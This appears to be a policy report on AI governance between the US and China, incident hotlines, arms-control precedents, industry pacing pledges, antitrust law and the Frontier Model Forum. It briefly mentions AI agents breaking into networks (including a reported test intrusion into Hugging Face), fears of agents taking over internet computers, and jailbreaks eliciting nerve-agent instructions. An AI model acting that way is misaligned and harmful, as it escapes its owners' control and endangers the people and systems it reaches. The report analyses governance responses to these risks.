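Deciding which events must be reported is harder for AI than for nuclear accidents. Radiation can be measured, but it may take weeks to establish the damage from an AI agent that has broken into a company's network. A rule based on the total damage would therefore bring warnings too late. A better trigger would be something a developer can know within hours, such as whether its agent is running on machines it was never supposed to reach. The Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for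 AI strategy, has urged the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

A government may hesitate to tell a rival about a failure by one of its own companies, but the best reason to do so is to prevent the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might conclude that the US government had sent it, and retaliate. A warning that identifies the agent and explains how to block it would make this less likely, and it need not reveal how the developer built the model.

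The receiver also has to believe the warning, since a government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. Logs of what the agent did would help, but a developer may not want to hand them to a foreign government. The two sides could agree beforehand on a short set of records that the sender must keep and show on request.

A hotline between governments also has to work in a crisis. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent test messages around the clock. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty to acknowledge every message, regular exercises and operators below the rank of minister would make such a refusal less likely.

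The nuclear convention allows states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but doesn't require them to. A channel for reporting AI accidents will probably have the same gap for military systems, even though their accidents are the ones a rival is most likely to misread.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the China–US AI dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents rather than just ensure they are reported. They would also require much more agreement on how to test a model, which diplomats and trade negotiators can't work out alone.

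### Scientists under government supervision

From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together on a comparable problem through the US–China Arms Control Exchange. It connected the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia with Chinese nuclear institutes.

1. Steering committees of government officials approved the topics and the participants.
2. The two sides agreed on security rules before the scientists met, so that everyone knew which subjects were off limits.
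3. The laboratory scientists did the technical work themselves, through workshops, visits and joint projects.

They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying arms control agreements. They mostly shared procedures and general techniques and avoided weapon designs. Someone can learn to put an alarm on a storage vault, or to notice that material is missing, without learning anything about the bombs.

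The exchange involved only a handful of institutes and projects. Its most visible result was a July 1998 joint demonstration in Beijing of a combined system for protecting and tracking nuclear material. This introduced Chinese specialists to modern equipment, and scientists on both sides got to know each other. It is hard to tell how much the exchange improved security at Chinese sites, because China publishes little about them.

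American politics ended this cooperation. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and missile technology. Critics disputed much of the Cox report, and its main accusations concerned espionage, not the work the steering committees had approved. But contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories had become politically damaging, and Congress restricted foreign scientists' visits to American laboratories. The governments later resumed some work on civilian nuclear security, and in 2016 a joint training centre opened in Beijing.

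The United States had a similar exchange with Russia on the safety and security of nuclear warheads, which lasted from 1994 to 2005. It had firmer support because the two countries had arms reduction treaties to verify and Washington feared that poorly guarded Soviet material would be stolen or sold. Their scientists also did more sensitive work. They worked on detectors that could measure a container of plutonium and show only a green or red light, so that an inspector would learn whether the contents matched the declaration but nothing about the design. AI verification needs something similar for data centres.

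Both exchanges concentrated on keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, which is easier for rivals than limiting what they might do to each other. An AI exchange could begin similarly, with officials approving a project on preventing criminals from misusing an open-weight model. Scientists from national institutes could then run the experiments on a model both sides can already download, so nobody would need access to a company's unreleased system. The results might not carry over to more capable models, but the scientists would have agreed on methods and would know whom to contact.

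Security rules would not have saved the 1990s exchange, because the political attack on it did not depend on proof that anyone had broken them. They would still help a future exchange if officials kept a record of everything the scientists discussed and showed it to legislators from both parties in advance. Another scandal is a real risk. In November 2026, a spying controversy around the chipmaker Nvidia increased pressure in Washington for tighter controls, though China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

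### Treaties with an inspecting agency

The strongest form of government cooperation is a treaty under which outsiders check compliance. One of the most detailed drafts for AI is the 2025 proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed in 2022. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring of them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit some research, since better methods could make smaller training runs dangerous.

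Sixteen chips fit into two ordinary AI servers, so inspectors would certainly miss some clusters of that size. The limit still makes sense because such clusters are slow. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 16,000 would need less than two days. Inspectors can therefore tolerate missing small clusters as long as they find the large ones, which use enough electricity to be conspicuous.

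The US and Chinese governments would have to stop their own companies from building better models and let others verify that they had done so. That is much further from current policy than anything in the dialogue between the two countries. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for less. It calls on governments to agree internationally on a few unacceptable uses and behaviours by the end of 2026.

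Arms control gives some idea of what a treaty could achieve. The table summarises the five agreements that Wasil and colleagues examined.

| Agreement | How members check compliance | Who decides | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency inspects nuclear facilities | A board of 35 countries | Iran worked secretly on nuclear weapons |
| START treaties between the United States and Russia | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | A joint commission, by consensus | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 |
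| Chemical Weapons Convention | An agency inspects sites and oversees destruction | A council of 41 countries | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports | Members share information | All members, by consensus | Members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | Conferences of members | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |

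Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the biological convention is their clearest evidence. The United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with it partly because inspectors might see companies' confidential information, and AI developers would raise the same objection. But five cases are too few to show how much inspection achieves by itself. The chemical convention's members also gave their agency far more money and staff than the biological convention has, and most of them had little wish to keep chemical weapons.

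Inspection also can't make a state comply. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. After the agency reported Iran, the Council imposed sanctions that contributed to the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president, even though the agency's inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to it.

The IAEA is a poor model for an agreement between the leading AI powers, even though politicians mention it most. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't acquire them. An AI agency modeled on it would inspect everyone except the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. Both countries also have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not punish either of them.

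The START treaties fit that relationship better. Two rivals inspected each other, and each complied largely because the other could stop complying if it didn't. The first treaty let inspectors stay permanently at the gates of certain missile factories and examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. This kind of arrangement is fragile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missile numbers. Both sides said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it.

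The IAEA offers a model for involving countries beyond the leading AI powers. It reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its members elect the rest with attention to geography. It also helps members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which gives poorer countries a reason to accept inspection. An AI agency could reserve seats in the same way and offer members access to safe models or help with cyber defence. Setting up such an agency would take time. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but its members agreed on its most extensive inspection powers only in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A treaty written around today's training methods could be obsolete before it came into force, so members would need a quick way to change its technical limits.

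### When a government channel is failing

Governments rarely announce that a dialogue has failed, and they may keep meeting long after it has stopped being useful. A lack of technical content is an early sign of failure. After two or three rounds, officials should have produced something an engineer could use, such as a definition of an incident, a test format or a list of people to call. If they have published only their shared belief in human control, they probably haven't begun the technical work. A testing partnership that never gets access to a model before its release is also a bad sign.

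Elections are a more predictable danger. The Geneva talks and the Iran deal both lost American support after a change of president. Congress can also change the conditions while the same president is in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Technical agencies are somewhat better protected than presidential dialogues, because their staff usually stay and can revive an old project when politicians allow it.

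Export disputes can also draw attention away from safety. Bessent kept chips out of the alert proposal, but he and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. If negotiations over chips or rare earths break down, the people who are supposed to be defining an AI incident would also have to rescue the trade talks. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving the incident channel to a separate technical office, even if Bessent and He remain in charge of the dialogue.

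The usual reply is that a thin channel is better than none, because officials who talk regularly are less likely to misread each other. Military talks between the US and China partly test this claim. Since 1998 the two militaries have had an agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They met under it in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, even though the new chip rule was only days old, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China had suspended these meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The meetings were therefore still suspended when the balloon incident happened.

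A limited communication channel can survive a trade dispute and still disappear in the kind of crisis it was meant for. Governments are tempted to suspend talks because doing so signals anger with almost no immediate downside. Two governments that set up an AI incident channel could promise to keep it open even if they suspend their wider dialogue. Neither could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be more embarrassing than cancelling a meeting. The channel is cheap enough to be worth having even if it prevents only one misunderstanding, though no one could count how many it prevented.

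Scott Moore, however, argues in Foreign Policy that AI laboratories may find a way to cooperate that governments cannot, according to the one-line summary of his article in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS Why Henry Kissinger Was Right About AI*.

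## Direct agreements between firms, and the limits competition law sets

AI companies can reach an understanding faster than governments, but the promises they are most likely to keep are also the ones most likely to break competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Six days later, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

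### Making the same promise

The easiest thing firms can do together is publish the same pledge, because they need no contract and each is responsible only for its own conduct. The Biden administration obtained voluntary AI safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about 53%, and 11 companies got no points for their promise to protect model weights. The low scores partly reflect secrecy, since a company may protect its weights well without describing how, but a promise that outsiders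 can't check does little to reassure competitors.

The most international pledge of this kind is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what point a model's severe risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that point.

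Compliance with the first part is easy to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the AI-testing nonprofit METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. The eight signatories not on the list included the French company Mistral and all three Chinese companies. xAI had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which appeared in August.

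It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google said it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, let companies withhold some commercially sensitive information, and name nobody to settle such disputes.

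The 20 signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, did not sign, but both were among 17 companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Similar promises on both sides of a political divide are better than none, but neither group committed to share any information with the other.

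### Testing a competitor's model

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's released models. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, ran its own tests and published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models on most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on one test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

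Both companies published some results that were unflattering to their own models, which is a reason to take the rest seriously, even though either could have used the exercise to embarrass a competitor. But each company chose its own tests, and neither was bound to repeat the exercise. Access also depended on commercial relations. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

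A contract could make such testing more useful by giving each company access some weeks before a release, limiting what the testers may do with the answers, and keeping access open during a commercial dispute. Each company would still have to decide for itself whether to act on the findings, for legal reasons explained below.

### How long a promise lasts

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

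OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies had made a demanding promise on their own and then made it depend on what their competitors did. The pact model in the third decision predicts this, because a firm that takes a precaution alone bears the full burden and gets little of the benefit. Two companies are a small sample, though, and Anthropic did not give up on self-imposed rules, since it replaced its pledge with new public reports on risk.

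In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A conditional promise should last longer than an unconditional one, because a company that keeps it doesn't fall behind. But if competitors accept the condition, the result looks much more like an agreement between the firms.

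### The call for pacing

Amodei's September essay took up the same idea. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

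Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside it and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
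3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He preferred regulation, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work together voluntarily on standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

The replies were quick and mostly short. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and called independent evaluators "a great idea", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI clearly matched only the first step, which each company can take by itself.

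Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The objection has some basis, because Amodei had left Chinese companies out of the second step and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. The plan relies on governments to include China later, through the kind of dialogue that had produced little technical content by December.

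In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) put much more weight on legislation. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits on self-improving AI and measures to pace the frontier. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also argued that a leading company can influence its competitors to adopt better safety practices, but admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks the safety practices that Anthropic encourages others to copy are far too weak.

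### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies accepted four voluntary measures, including stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported that day.

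The Accord places more requirements on how a company runs itself than the Seoul commitments do, but its signatories are far less international, as all six are American. No Chinese, European, Korean or Canadian developer signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which own large shares of the world's AI computing power, did not sign either. A foreign government that wants to benefit from the Accord has no domestic signatory to ask about it.

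The companies made no promises in the Accord about how fast they would develop AI, so it does little toward Amodei's second step but avoids the most serious legal problem. The regular meetings carry more risk, because competitors who meet to discuss audit standards could easily start discussing when their next models will be ready.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A court applying it to AI companies would have to answer three questions.

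1. Did the companies agree on anything? A company that delays a model by its own decision does not violate Section 1, even if a competitor then does the same.
2. What did they agree to restrict? Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing the companies' reasons. Price fixing is one, and limiting output is another. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.
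3. If the companies may give reasons, does safety count? The precedents suggest that it may not.

Suppose a developer discovers that a series of harmless-looking requests gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It warns a competitor whose model may have the same flaw. The competitor can repair its model or ignore the warning, and it can still release new products whenever it likes. Customers lose nothing and probably get a safer product sooner.

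Suppose that the two companies agree not to release their next models until both have fixed the flaw. The public may be safer, but customers have to wait, and neither company risks losing them to the other in the meantime. Felstead explains that an output restriction can cover the development of a product as well as its sale. A joint delay therefore risks automatic condemnation, even if the motive is good.

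Sharing information can also breach competition law. If the first developer adds that its repair will take until June, its competitor learns not to expect a new model from it before then. A good incident report would describe the flaw and the repair but leave out the release schedule.

AI developers might be able to avoid the automatic rule by arguing that nobody can sell safe frontier models without some coordination. The Supreme Court did not apply that rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), from which Felstead takes the court's warning about output limits, because it reasoned that a sports league can't exist without some agreement between the teams. It heard the association's reasons but still ruled against it. The developers' argument would be harder to prove, since they already sell models separately and describe them as safe.

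Even under the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would be an obstacle to such agreements. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

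Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors, because firms can use them to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without a trial.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most detailed pause proposal for AI. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. The table compares four versions of the proposal and includes Felstead's assessment of their legal risks.

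| Version | What makes a developer stop | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure and its own judgement | Low | Others can carry on |
| Formal agreement | A promise to its competitors | High | A court may treat it as an output restriction |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | In between | One firm's failed test still halts another firm's product |
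| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Agreements between firms to pause development become legally riskier as they become more effective. Commitments, notifications and checks make it harder for a developer to cheat, but they are also proof of the agreement and its terms. A shared auditor reduces the legal risk but does not remove it.

### The lawsuit against four developers

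On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), they allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown, mostly through Amodei's essay and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis on 12 September. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

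ETV Bharat reports that they accept a company's right to slow down by itself and to ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object that the companies took a shortcut by acting together.

The plaintiffs have only alleged this, and they would have to prove that a public essay and some short replies amounted to an agreement. American courts require more than evidence that competitors acted alike, and Altman's and Musk's posts set no date, limit or schedule. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm, which may be difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. Their case would be stronger if internal messages showed that the companies had privately agreed on the details.

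In October, SpaceXAI was trying to leave the case and take its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision concerned who stays in the lawsuit, so we can't infer from it whether the judge thinks the companies agreed to anything.

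In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court to stop them from developing and releasing new models, arguing that the companies endanger the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If both suits went ahead, a developer could face claims both for slowing down with its competitors and for failing to stop. It can still reduce both risks by deciding on its own to delay a dangerous model.

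### A waiver, guidance or existing law

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but did not need an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times. They may have had different conversations in mind. OpenAI can let in evaluators without anyone's permission, but an agreement between companies to limit the rate of progress would worry an antitrust lawyer. The lawsuit also supports Amodei's request, because a company that has seen a public essay quickly lead to a federal case may avoid even lawful private talks.

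Officials from both political parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption, according to statements collected in a legal briefing on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, replied that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

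These officials are probably right about warnings, testing and research, but their reassurance doesn't cover pacing. It also wouldn't stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing.

Other critics believe that the leading developers want to shut out their rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it while preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should police itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the fullest version of the argument. It claims that pacing would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending without fear that a competitor would overtake them, while expensive rules would burden start-ups and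 developers of open-weight models. It compares verification to the published freight rates of American railways, which helped railway cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts.

The railway comparison is apt because a cartel and a safety pact both need to detect cheating. But the critics overlook how a slowdown can also help rivals, since start-ups and Chinese developers can catch up if five leading companies slow down and nobody else has to. Exclusion is a serious danger mainly when the leaders write rules that also bind companies outside the agreement. Someone designing an agreement can check whether those rules apply only above some level of risk, whether smaller developers had a say in them, and whether the companies that wrote them also decide who has complied.

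Many lawyers want guidance instead of an exemption. Their model is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That reassurance covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output, customers or business plans. Mondaq considers the statement a useful template for sharing incident reports and information about AI model vulnerabilities, but not for agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

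Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed a formal exemption. Many would welcome guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert objected even to weighing safety against competition, because the engineers' case may forbid it and other social goals might then be weighed too. The Chamber is a business lobby and published selected answers without counting them, so its summary gives only a rough idea of expert opinion.

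Guidance also describes only what the agencies intend to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but they aren't bound by it. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies that share cyber threat information from antitrust liability, so a narrow exemption for safety information has a precedent. But the law covers computer security and probably wouldn't protect a warning about a model that gives advice on pathogens. It also lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily.

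A president's support does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint buying programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. By the same reasoning, Trump's signature on the White House Accord would not protect the companies if they used its meetings to agree on a delay.

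Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closer to what Amodei asked for. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence and supervises. The government used it in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI, and officials would have to be much more involved than Amodei suggested.

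Guidance and quick business review letters would probably be enough for information exchange. Pacing needs a statute or a regulation based on one, because a company that obeys a binding rule isn't conspiring with its competitors. This solution has unusually wide support. Amodei calls for it in his second essay, the subscribers suing Anthropic and the other three developers don't object to companies requesting it, and Felstead considers it the cleanest option, though also the least likely in the near term.

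### Why an American waiver stops at the border

AI developers sell their models in many countries, each with its own competition law, so an American waiver would protect them only from claims under American law.

The European Union's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of its treaty, specifically prohibits those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if the companies show that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The carmakers had met to discuss technical questions, much as AI developers cooperating on safety would.

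In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, the European Court of Justice held that European competition law applied to American producers who had sold pulp to Europe through an export association exempt from US antitrust rules, because they had carried out their alleged agreement in Europe. The US exemption permitted them to cooperate but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both laws. The court later annulled most of the findings against the producers for lack of proof, but its reasoning about the exemption would apply equally to a waiver for AI companies.

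Britain has a similar prohibition and its own regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. In 2023 the authority published guidance on environmental agreements and invited companies to discuss their plans with it. It said it did not expect to fine companies that discussed their plans and followed its advice. Britain could offer AI developers the same arrangement for safety agreements, which would be especially useful for companies that already share models with the UK's AI Security Institute.

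China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology, with exceptions for some public-interest purposes. It applies to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in the Chinese market. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to the law because they do not offer their models in mainland China. Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, has already faced a Chinese antitrust investigation. Global Times describes pacing as a way to hold China back, so Chinese regulators might have political as well as legal reasons to examine an American pact.

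Companies that wanted to coordinate the pace of development would therefore need several governments to approve the plan or, better, to require it by law. Companies can share safety information much more easily, because they can design the exchange to stay within the law almost everywhere.

### A checklist for a lawful exchange

The four conditions below draw on the 2014 statement and the precautions the Mondaq briefing recommends. They reduce the legal risk but do not remove it, and companies would still need advice for each country where they operate.

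1. Narrow subject. The companies write down which information they will exchange and why, for example working methods of getting round a model's safeguards, signs of an attack, and repairs. If a discussion moves on to the pace of development, a lawyer in the meeting stops it.
2. No commercial data. Reports leave out prices, customers, costs, training budgets, unreleased capabilities and release dates. If engineers need some of this to understand an incident, an independent third party can receive it and pass on only the technical warning.
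3. Independent decisions. Each company decides for itself whether to repair, delay or withdraw a model, and keeps a record of its reasons. Nobody promises to wait for anyone else, and nobody punishes a company that goes ahead.
4. Open participation. Any developer that can protect the information may join on the same published terms, including start-ups, foreign companies and developers of open-weight models. If the companies exclude someone for security reasons, they record the reason and let that developer appeal. They also send urgent warnings to non-members whose systems have the same flaw.

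## Working through an industry body

An exchange that meets those four conditions needs someone to hold the confidential reports, remove the release dates and decide which developers may join. Companies could hire a law firm to do this, but if they expect the exchange to run for years, it makes sense to set up an organisation with its own staff.

An industry body can do several things that separate pledges can't. Its staff keep working when a member's own safety team is busy with a launch, and members can tell it things they would never publish. It can replace members' differently worded safety frameworks with one standard. A strong body also sends inspectors from one member to another and can expel a member that fails inspection.

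Having the body in place before an emergency is also useful. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks and Covid-19, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions. They want AI developers to build crisis coordination into their current industry bodies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

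Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum's *Membership* page listed these six companies in mid-2025, but not SpaceXAI or any company from outside the United States.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that is funded by member fees and does not lobby. Representatives of its members sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The founders had planned for some outside influence through an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, which they promised at the launch in *Our purpose*. A 2024 version of *Our mission* still included that promise, but by September 2026 the Forum's description of its governance no longer mentioned an advisory board.

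An applicant to the Forum must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publish how it evaluates and reduces their risks, and prove that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and help pay for the Forum for at least three years. These are sensible entry requirements, but they don't provide for checking members later or removing those that stop meeting them.

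The technical bar for membership is lower than the word "frontier" suggests. A model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can be most of a year behind and still qualify. Several Chinese developers would probably pass that test, and their absence has more to do with politics than with technical ability.

The Forum's main achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

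- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to write guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. It also announced a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

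The update gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell how many warnings members exchange each year or whether any member has fixed a model because of one. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the average time to fix a problem without helping attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published more than a dozen briefs and technical reports, on subjects such as measuring training compute, biosafety thresholds and third-party assessments. The latest, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, offers a common way to rate how dangerous a successful jailbreak is. This shared scale would also help governments that set up an incident channel. But the Forum's publications are only advice, so members can ignore them.

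In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and rightly warned that a mechanism designed to do both may do neither well. Engineers need to speak freely when they share half-confirmed suspicions, while a government needs formal notices it can act on to protect the public. The Forum is designed for information sharing. It can't inspect or fine its members, or compel them to report anything.

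### A planned authority with undecided powers

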